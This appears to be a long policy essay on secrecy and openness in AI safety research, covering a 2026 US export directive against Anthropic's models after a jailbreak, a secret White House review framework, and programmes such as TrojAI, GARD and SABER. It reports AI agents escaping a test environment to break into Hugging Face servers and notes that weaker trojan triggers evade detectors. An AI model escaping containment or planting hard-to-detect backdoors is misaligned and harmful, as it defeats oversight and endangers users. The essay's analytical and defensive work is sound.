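On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls on dual-use technology, sent Anthropic a directive about its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. According to Protect Democracy, nobody had before used this export-control authority to control access to an AI model.

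Gold reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the directive required Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government thus applied the idea behind a deemed export. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, including Americans.

The government's reason was that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. If Anthropic was right, the developers of those models could have used the finding to repair them. Publishing it immediately would also have helped attackers, so a delay while developers made repairs would have been defensible. The usual practice is to tell the affected developers privately.

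Commerce relaxed the restriction in the last full week of June by letting Anthropic provide Mythos to government-approved organisations. Anthropic had by then worked with officials on risks that neither side disclosed. On 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, ending the episode after 18 days. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked closely with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

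CAISI had little to do with the government's decision. According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the decision came out of a contest between officials and business leaders with access to the president. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not compare the decision with the government's own tests.

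The directive restricted only access, so an Anthropic employee who had already discovered something about Mythos could still write it up. But it interfered with new research. Studying a model requires using it, so a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic could not work on either model while the ban lasted. Read literally, the ban would also have covered testers at the UK AI Security Institute, even though Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos and Fable credits the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none.

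At about the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the government had imposed a harsher restriction on Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI agreed, though it said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

### The undisclosed review framework

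On 14 July the White House announced the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called GOLD EAGLE. It published a short press release but did not name the participating companies or disclose the terms on which they took part.

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told the news site Axios that the administration had met its deadline for completing the framework for reviewing models before release, but declined to describe its contents. The official indicated that the framework was unclassified, but said the White House would not publicise something merely for that reason. The next day, the White House met with selected companies to go over the framework.

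Outsiders know about the framework from press reports, which cite sources briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects these reports. The framework covers closed-source models, whose developers do not release the weights, if their advanced capabilities could endanger national security. It excludes open models, and it apparently does not clearly define advanced capabilities or national security risk. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log every use and restrict its own employees' access.

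The limit on employees' use of the model could matter to AI safety research. In the weeks before release, a developer's staff look for faults while they are still easy to repair. If "restricted" means that only a few named people may use the model, the safety team could be among them and continue its work, but if it means that almost nobody may, the review would interrupt that work. Other companies and governments cannot tell which meaning applies because they have not seen the text.

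The White House also refused to say who the trusted partners would be or whether they included any foreign government. A country outside the arrangement would therefore not know what test a model had passed or which other countries had received it early.

Critics objected at once. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Semafor argued that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and that total secrecy gives people no reason to trust the evaluations. But it partly defended the White House, arguing that officials had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In its view, the framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming, and a state would want to keep knowledge about offensive cyber capabilities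 private anyway.

That defence works well for the results of a cyber test, and perhaps for the test itself, but less well for the procedure. An attacker would learn very little from a rule on how long a review lasts, who conducts it and how a company qualifies as a trusted partner.

Protect Democracy made a more practical objection, based on an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Other developers could study the failure within about six weeks, but they could not tell whether the government's review tested for it, or whether their repairs duplicated or contradicted federal requirements. The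 point about wasted effort is fair, though the group was arguing its own case and did not identify a developer who had been delayed.

### The lawsuit and the refusal of 30 October

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had too few people to search for the records. On 1 September the group sued that office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Allen (2026) wrote in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group acted because it believed the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could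 have them, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

The first records arrived within two weeks, but officials had blacked out almost everything in the 132 pages. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus obtained a copy but could learn little from it except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told him that terms known only to a few powerful people invite corruption, as well as mistakes that more openness would have prevented.

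In September the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, goes through the government's index of the 30 records, which total 60 pages.

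| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government claimed that disclosing national security information in the records could cause "grave damage". It said it withheld the names of trusted partners because they came from confidential customer lists, which companies had submitted for national security purposes. It withheld the draft order on the grounds that presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice are confidential. That draft was the only document it identified as covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

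The government's case for withholding is strongest for the customer lists. A company has a commercial interest in keeping its customers' names from competitors, and a list of the organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest a foreign intelligence service. The claim under exemption 3 is harder to assess. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with it. The Act does not obviously cover a framework that the government wrote itself.

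### Was the framework classified?

In August an official called the framework unclassified, but in October the government withheld it under exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information. At least three explanations are possible.

The framework may contain some classified material. Protect Democracy itself accepts that the document refers to classified benchmarks and thresholds, and says it isn't asking for those. The official could have been right about the framework in general even if a few passages were classified. In that case the government should release the rest, unless exemption 3 or 5 covers it. The government maintains that it cannot reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

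Alternatively, someone may have classified the document after 3 August. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify information after receiving a request for it, if the information has not been officially released. But the agency must do so document by document, and a senior official must personally take part in the decision or direct it.

The government may instead have claimed the exemption wrongly. The selected companies saw the framework at meetings in August, and anyone who reads classified information needs a clearance. A judge therefore has a reason to ask who attended. The meetings don't prove that the text was unclassified, because large AI companies employ people with clearances.

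The first explanation is the simplest one that fits the known facts, because the order made the benchmarking secret but not the framework. A judge could settle the question by reading seven pages in private. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November.

### CAISSI in November

By November the testing unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

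Two former officials said CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften the unit's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. It said the president had established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

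Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy and executive discretion. He objected that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The new force's makeup supports his description, since the director of national intelligence leads it and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member. Boston 25 News' *Justice Department moves to have lawsuit dismissed* reported that later in November the White House named the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, to replace Cairncross as national cyber director.

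CAISSI also has far less money than its British counterpart. AP puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer wrote in July that the British institute had almost six times as much. The reports differ mainly on the American budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. The two reports imply similar British budgets, roughly $80 million and $90 million.

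The gap in funding complicates comparing the two institutes' openness. The British institute also has more than three times the staff, so it would probably publish more even if both governments had the same secrecy rules.

AP's report that CAISSI had "stopped publishing its research" was no longer quite true sixteen days later, on 24 November, when the unit released a draft document on evaluation methods for public comment by 22 February. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system's help than without it. Testers often measure uplift to judge whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers and safety institutes in other countries can read and use the draft.

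The unit stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, but by late November it was again publishing on how to conduct assessments. The June instruction, as the Journal described it, covered only those assessments of particular models. One draft is weak evidence of a settled policy, but it suggests that a government can keep test results under security control and still publish work on methods, even on a subject as sensitive as weapons.

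### Alignment research

The restrictions of 2026 applied to evaluations, the rules for releasing models and, for 18 days, two models. Of these restrictions, only the classified benchmarking process formally made a research method secret, and that method measures what a model can do rather than making it behave as its developers intend.

No alignment method is publicly known to have been classified, and the court filings and press reports about these events mention no classified alignment method or technique for interpreting a model's internal workings. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a government would have no reason to announce that it had classified one. CAISI's assessments attracted attention because people were used to reading them, but a method developed in a classified programme from the start could stay secret without outsiders noticing.

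## What defence agencies, national laboratories and safety institutes publish

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the American intelligence services. Anyone can download much of the AI safety research they fund, so military funding does not reliably lead to secrecy. Of five well-documented programmes begun by these agencies since 2017, they planned four with publication in mind. Only SABER, in which DARPA attacks battlefield systems to find their weaknesses, operates under secrecy rules.

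### Explainable AI and GARD

DARPA conceived its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, describes the aim as helping users understand, trust and manage AI systems. The agency set two test problems of military interest, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, according to its web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven teams built systems that could explain their output, and another team studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA expected the eleven teams to contribute software to an open-source toolkit.

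In February 2019 DARPA announced GARD, a four-year programme to develop defences against inputs altered to fool a model, such as a street sign with stickers on it. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), listed publications, source code and a testbed "in a form usable by other organizations" among the things the agency was buying.

DARPA did not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research under GARD, but it reserved the right to require permission to publish results that were highly likely to disclose how military systems performed. It also barred the teams from inventing new attacks. They had to test their defences against attacks that other researchers had already published, which made the programme less likely to produce anything an enemy could use.

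DARPA released GARD's testbed, datasets and tools to outside researchers in December 2021, before the programme ended (DARPA, 2021). According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, they were built by researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and two defence contractors, MITRE and Two Six Technologies. Anyone can install *Armory-library*, which draws on that work, with a single command. Less information is public about the funding. Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, described their award only as "multimillion-dollar".

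GARD's manager told the news site MeriTalk that cryptographers had found technology improves when its makers let others try to break it. If outsiders find the flaws in a defence before an enemy does, publication increases the funder's private benefit ($\beta$ in Cornes and Sandler's model), so even a ministry that cares nothing for other countries may want to publish.

### TrojAI

IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker could poison the training data of a system that monitors a network for intruders, so that it ignores any traffic carrying the trigger. IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024) presents the trojan detectors as protection for the intelligence services' own AI systems.

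NIST, the civilian standards agency, ran the tests as a contest. It gave teams clean and trojaned models to practise on, ran their detectors on models the teams had not seen, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds that began with image classifiers in June 2020 and included large language models by April 2024. In its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, NIST even released models it had left out of the contest, with a warning that some might be badly trained.

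The final report came out in January 2026 and runs to more than 350 pages. In it, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe two main ways to find a trojan:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works much less well on large models.
- Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger. It takes more computing, but it was arguably the most successful method in the contest.

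The test teams also tried linear probes, similar to the UK AI Security Institute's lie detector. They trained a probe at each layer of a language model to recognise when a trojan was active, and scored each probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best layer's score, averaged across trojans, was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after the trigger.

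Some of the published results could help an attacker. Four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1 on the contest's language models. When the testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. Defenders can learn from this that a perfect score may mean little, but an attacker could also infer that a weaker trigger is harder to catch. Carnegie Mellon University staff did this analysis with Pentagon money, and the university lets anyone reuse it for non-commercial purposes.

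TrojAI also produced knowledge about ordinary safety failures. Its detectors sometimes raised false alarms on clean models that had learned a bad shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues found that some of the same methods could help find and fix these flaws. The research was a joint product, since the intelligence services wanted protection from sabotage and other developers got a way to look for accidental faults.

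IARPA also disclosed the programme's limits. Nobody could remove a trojan with certainty, and the teams studied no models larger than seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the models accept too many possible inputs for the older detection methods to search. They had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers, though they found that people around the world had used the datasets. They also expected other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work.

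### AI Quantified and SABER

DARPA's next programmes took different approaches to publication. In June 2024 the agency announced AI Quantified, a programme to find mathematical guarantees of what a generative model can do. Developers can test a model on some problems but can't be sure how it will perform on others. DARPA wanted methods that use test results to predict performance on untested problems, to within 5% at the simplest level.

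The terms in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) are even more open than GARD's. DARPA expected the work to be unclassified and did not anticipate any limits on publishing fundamental research. It strongly encouraged open-source licences and wanted code in repositories that the wider research community could inspect. Teams would test their methods on models such as Meta's Llama, whose weights are already public. Foreign organisations could apply if they complied with export controls and other laws. But the government kept sole discretion to decide whether a project counted as fundamental research.

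Contractors have had time to produce some public work under these terms. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a contract notice, records an award to the research institute SRI International in May 2025. Another contractor, Kitware, announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* that its team would present a poster that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

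In March 2025 the same DARPA office announced SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which is building a red team to test AI systems that the military intends to use. In the first exercise the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second it tries to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The team may hack the system, interfere with its sensors, poison its training data or place printed patterns where its cameras will see them.

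DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, scores the red team with this formula:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one. Each $\theta$ weights a quantity by its importance in that exercise. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% over each nine-month exercise, which means reducing the weighted sum by about 29%. A technique that scores well is a quick, cheap way to disable an American military vehicle, so DARPA has an obvious reason not to publish it.

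DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells bidders that SABER is "a non-fundamental research program". Everyone who works on it, including university subcontractors, needs DARPA's approval before publishing. Lead contractors must be able to store Secret material, and everyone at the program's exercises needs a Secret clearance. A foreign student with permanent US residence may work for a subcontractor only if the team keeps the student away from the classified parts. SABER's classification guide is controlled unclassified information, so outsiders can't look up which parts are classified.

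Some of this work may still be published. DARPA told one bidder that a good amount of the research between exercises could probably be unclassified, and research that needs approval for release may still receive it. The agency planned to start SABER in November 2025 and finish two years later, so it is too early to judge what DARPA will release.

The same DARPA office commissioned GARD and SABER, and both concern attacks on machine learning. GARD's teams built defences against published attacks, while SABER's teams develop new attacks on particular military systems, and DARPA told bidders that defence was outside SABER's scope. A general move towards secrecy at DARPA doesn't explain the difference well, because the agency was still awarding AI Quantified contracts two months after it announced SABER. *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, in Military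 & Aerospace Electronics, reports that DARPA has more recently asked for basic and applied research on AI that people can check by logic, along with software libraries to support it. This resembles the work DARPA has usually left open.

### The Energy Department's laboratories

The US Energy Department's national laboratories do both open science and nuclear weapons work. Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, but seven of its researchers also worked on TrojAI's tests and are named on its public report.

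Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee set up its Center for AI Security Research in 2023 to study how attackers could exploit AI systems. Its early partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security. Oak Ridge scientists publish AI research in ordinary journals and conferences, but a partner that asks them to examine its system may want to keep any weaknesses they find private. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration had to draw on secret knowledge when it worked with Anthropic on a classifier that flags dangerous nuclear questions.

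Much of the laboratories' AI work now falls under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models into a single platform. Officials must vet users and collaborators and enforce classification and export-control requirements on the data and models. The platform is meant to speed up scientific discovery rather than to advance AI safety, but these rules would apply to any safety researcher who wanted to use it.

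These rules restrict the tools more directly than the findings. If a cleared American team used the platform to develop a safety method and then published it, a foreign laboratory could read the paper but might be unable to repeat the experiment. Such a paper would be less useful than the TrojAI releases, which included the models.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has a security mandate and still publishes research. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, directed it towards threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and arranged for it to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. More than a year later, the institute released the lie detector that researchers in Dhaka used.

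The institute has been more open with its tools than with its test results. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. That month it also published results for five language models, but it identified them by colours instead of names, so readers could not tell which company's model had produced which result. In November 2024 it did name a model, in a joint report with its American counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

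In 2026 the British institute reported on frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and on actions models took without permission. Security officials had reason to be interested in both subjects, as they had in the assessments that CAISI stopped publishing in June, so subject matter alone can't explain why the two countries publish differently. The British institute also has more money and staff, and its government has not ordered a comparable halt.

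In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offered outside researchers up to £1 million each. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. University researchers depend on publication for their careers, so funding them makes secrecy less likely even if the grant terms don't mention openness.

### Chinese state-funded research

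The Chinese state funds AI safety research through state universities, grant bodies such as the National Natural Science Foundation, and government-backed laboratories. In 2023 a team at Peking University released BeaverTails, a set of more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for harmful content. Researchers in other countries can use it to train and test safer models, although the licence excludes commercial use.

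The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government support, has released work on more dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it joined Concordia AI, a co-publisher of the 2025 report on AI safety as a public good, in publishing a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It also published results from testing Chinese and foreign models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Foreign developers could use both the framework and the test results.

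These are civilian institutions, so their openness is poor evidence of how open the Chinese military is. China's secrecy law gives officials broad power to withhold scientific work, and the military has no reason to disclose weaknesses in its AI systems. A fair comparison would pair Peking University with an American university that has a civilian grant, and SABER with a Chinese military programme that outsiders probably can't see.

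### What predicts openness

The American programmes differ in what they study and in how close the work is to military use.

| Programme | What the teams study | Stage of the work | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Prototype systems | Research | Open-source toolkit expected |
| GARD | Published attacks on models | Research | No limits expected on fundamental research |
| TrojAI | Models made for the contest | Research | Public leaderboard, datasets and final report |
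| AI Quantified | Open models such as Llama | Research | Unclassified, with open-source licences encouraged |
| SABER | Vehicles and drones intended for battle | Operational testing | DARPA must approve publications; some work is Secret |

How closely research relates to a system that soldiers use looks like the best predictor of whether it is published. DARPA used much the same test in 2019, when it said it would restrict GARD results that were likely to disclose how military systems performed. Publishing a flaw in an army drone may help someone attack the forces using it, whereas everyone gets the same information about a public model when a researcher reports a flaw in Llama.

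The stage of research gives similar predictions, since early work rarely involves a finished weapon. Five programmes are too few to separate the effects of these factors. But TrojAI offers some evidence that publication depends more on which model a finding concerns than on whether the finding could help an attacker. IARPA published the TrojAI report even though it explained what kind of trojan the programme's best detectors might miss. The models were built for a contest, so the result did not expose any particular government system.

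Who does the work is a weaker guide to whether it will be published. Staff from a nuclear weapons laboratory took part in TrojAI, and a university could join SABER as long as it accepted DARPA's review. Universities tend to publish more, but partly because agencies send secret work elsewhere. For example, DARPA first decided that SABER would involve Secret material, and then required lead contractors who could handle it.

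If this pattern holds, most alignment and interpretability research will probably stay open for now, because researchers can do it on public models. That could change as armed forces adapt language models with their own classified data. SABER is little guide to how DARPA would handle such work, because it covers classification and detection models and excludes language models.

The visible programmes also make defence agencies look more open than they are. DARPA advertised SABER on its website, in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), because it needed bidders. An agency that already has a cleared contractor can skip the advertisement, and the US government runs some classified programmes whose existence it does not acknowledge. Four of the five programmes here (80%) had plans for openness. If there were also five secret programmes without such plans, the true share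 would be 40%, but outsiders would still calculate 80%.

Counting programmes is also a crude measure because a single secret one could cost more than all the open ones together. DARPA told SABER's bidders only that the programme's budget was "limited". An open call for proposals also doesn't guarantee that every result was published, since the public has little way of learning when a contracting officer refuses permission to publish.

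## Security reasons for secrecy and the research they cover

Unlike SABER's attacks on military vehicles and drones, most AI safety research reveals nothing about a particular weapon, so a government that wants to withhold it needs a broader argument. Officials could give four security reasons for withholding a safety result:

- It exposes flaws in AI systems that people are using.
- It contains knowledge that would make models more capable.
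- It deals with dangerous subject matter, such as how to make weapons.
- It would make a rival's military AI reliable enough to use in the field.

If a paper would expose flaws or weapons knowledge, a laboratory can often leave out those facts and publish the rest. The arguments that safety research could make models more capable or weapons more reliable are a bigger threat to openness, because they apply to the safety method itself.

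### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Five of his types bear on AI safety research:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The news that a nuclear bomb is possible would help a country that was deciding whether to try to build one.
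- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something potent that is already public.
- An enemy hazard comes from information that makes an enemy stronger.
- A development hazard comes from progress that gives people dangerous new abilities, whether or not they have a particular enemy.

The attention hazard weakens the common argument for publication that the facts are available anyway. An attacker has to search a huge number of options for the good ones. A red team does that search for its employer, and its report would save any other reader the same work.

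Secrecy can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. When the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright that Bostrom calls rather dull, the book became a bestseller. The export order on Anthropic's models likewise publicised the jailbreak that had prompted it.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these hazards are. He thinks the best response in many cases is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far exceed its harms. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to use classification to prevent embarrassment. But a flaw that would help an enemy usually also embarrasses the agency that bought the system, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency kept it secret for security or to avoid embarrassment.

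### Flaws in systems that people use

Publishing a flaw helps attackers exploit it and defenders repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2019), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask which effect is larger. Their answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many more people would look for a repair, whether a good repair exists, and how much it would cost to install everywhere.

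In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the software maker can write a patch that users install over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking that the same conditions hold. They compare AI with other fields where repair is harder. If somebody publishes a weakness in master-keyed locks, building owners may have to replace the locks. There may be no good defence against a new pathogen or a nuclear weapon.

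Shevlane and Dafoe are mainly concerned with people who use AI to exploit vulnerabilities in society rather than in computers. If a model can write convincing fraudulent messages, there is no equivalent of a software patch to protect the people who receive them.

Flaws inside AI models may also be harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A programmer can usually find the lines of code that cause a bug, change them and test the change. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so there is usually no single line to correct. Developers can train the model further, but this may only make the fault rarer. TrojAI's researchers found that nobody could remove a trojan with certainty. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, noted that models remained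 vulnerable to jailbreaks despite significant advances in alignment.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for every user at once. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises developers to preserve this ability. A company that has released a model's weights can't recall the copies. Guest and colleagues reported in 2023 that anyone with the weights of a large language model could largely remove its safety features for hundreds of dollars. An army can update its own drones, but it may have to test the new model before trusting it in combat, and an enemy could exploit the old one in the meantime.

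The main objection to secrecy is that an enemy may find the flaw independently. If so, withholding it leaves only the defenders ignorant, including civilian developers whose models have the same weakness. An episode from cryptography supports both sides. In the 1970s, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful way to break ciphers. They made the standard resistant to it and, after consulting the National Security Agency, kept the technique secret. Academics published it more than a decade later. The secret lasted long enough to be valuable, and the standard's users were protected in the meantime. But cryptographers elsewhere kept designing ciphers without knowing to guard against the technique.

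A comparable secret about AI would probably not last as long, because so many researchers study similar models. The argument for secrecy is strongest when the flaw belongs to one deployed system, few outsiders can examine it, and repairs are slow. The argument is much weaker when many public models share the flaw, since more people need the warning and more people could find the flaw themselves. Even for a deployed system, the argument justifies secrecy only until the owner repairs the flaw, unless no repair exists.

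### Safety knowledge that makes models more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers have used it to make models refuse harmful requests and to make them better at summarising text. According to Guest and colleagues, RLHF made GPT-4 more useful, so customers may have been willing to pay more for it, which would give OpenAI more money to train the next model. A safety method can therefore speed up AI development without offering any insight into how to build a more powerful model.

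Safety research sometimes contains an insight that helps developers build more capable models. Guest and colleagues cite a team that designed a model architecture for longer inputs and wrote that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Evaluation can have the same effect. Testers look for instructions that improve a model's performance so that they can measure the most it can do, and the instruction to "think step by step" improved performance on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some developers have since built this instruction into their reasoning models.

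Private researchers have withheld work without a government order. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent Berkeley group, had become the first to stop openly publishing all its findings, amid rising worries about human-level machine intelligence. Earlier that year, some experts questioned whether computer scientists should publish harmful findings by default. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) warned that suppressing research could slow the field.

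Guest and colleagues raise a good objection to their own concern. Many people are already trying to make models more capable, so safety research's accidental contribution may be small. Companies also profit from more useful models, and would probably have developed something like RLHF eventually even if a government had classified the first version.

A safety paper that would add little to the best models in the world may still help a rival that is behind. But that rival can also read a large open literature on making models more capable, so an official who defends secrecy on these grounds should be able to explain what the paper would add to that literature.

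Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to fund alignment work that does much more to reduce large risks than to increase usefulness, because companies will pay for usefulness anyway. Their examples include detecting when a model behaves in a novel way and deliberately creating misaligned models to study them. Governments that follow this advice will fund the research they have the least reason to keep secret on these grounds. A defence ministry paying for reliability, however, is more likely to fund safety research that also improves capabilities.

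For findings that could help both safety and dangerous capabilities, Guest and colleagues suggest considering sharing them only with people who work on safeguards, which would make them club goods. They acknowledge that this will often be the wrong approach because it makes findings harder to check and build on. For example, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found a mistake in an earlier lie detector because its code was public.

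Bostrom's later paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes between kinds of openness. It says that openness about safety measures is plausibly good for present and future generations, but that openness about source code and science could tighten competition between developers. This distinction is useful for a shutdown mechanism, but it is hard to apply to RLHF, because RLHF is a safety measure that also makes the product better.

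### Dangerous subject matter

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires questions that would matter to a weapon-maker and experts who can recognise a correct answer. The test may therefore contain the very knowledge that should be kept from weapon-makers. Anthropic's nuclear classifier, for example, drew on secret government knowledge. Cyber tests can also be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues observe that estimating the danger AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which the country would not want to show a rival.

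Publishing a good test set would create an attention hazard even if every fact in it were already public, because the set selects and organises the facts that matter. Sceptics can argue that much of this knowledge is public already, and Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were all in the public domain. Publishing the test set could also help someone who wanted to build a dangerous model, because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a numerical test would let them measure whether the model was getting closer to that goal.

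This is the most convincing security argument, but it covers few documents. It justifies withholding the questions, the answers and the model's replies, but not general methods such as those in NIST's draft on uplift. It also does not apply to tests of whether a model produces false or biased statements, because those tests need no secret knowledge.

A foreign developer might be able to learn its model's score on a government's secret test without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of secure computing environments that can run an evaluation while keeping the test data private. Both sides would still have to trust the environment, which is difficult if the developer suspects the government of building it to steal the model.

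### Reliable weapons for a rival

Armies have reason to hesitate to use AI that fails unpredictably. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could make military decision-makers more reluctant to use AI by pointing out how unreliable it often is. If unreliability holds armies back, research that makes AI reliable removes that restraint. For example, a commander in any country could use methods from DARPA's AI Quantified programme to decide whether to trust a targeting system, yet DARPA did not treat that as a reason for secrecy.

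Alignment has a similar difficulty, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". If the developer intends harm, alignment makes the system more harmful. Their example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Military researchers run the same risk with their own discoveries. Bostrom describes a country that develops new weapons, loses the designs to spies and then has to fight its own inventions.

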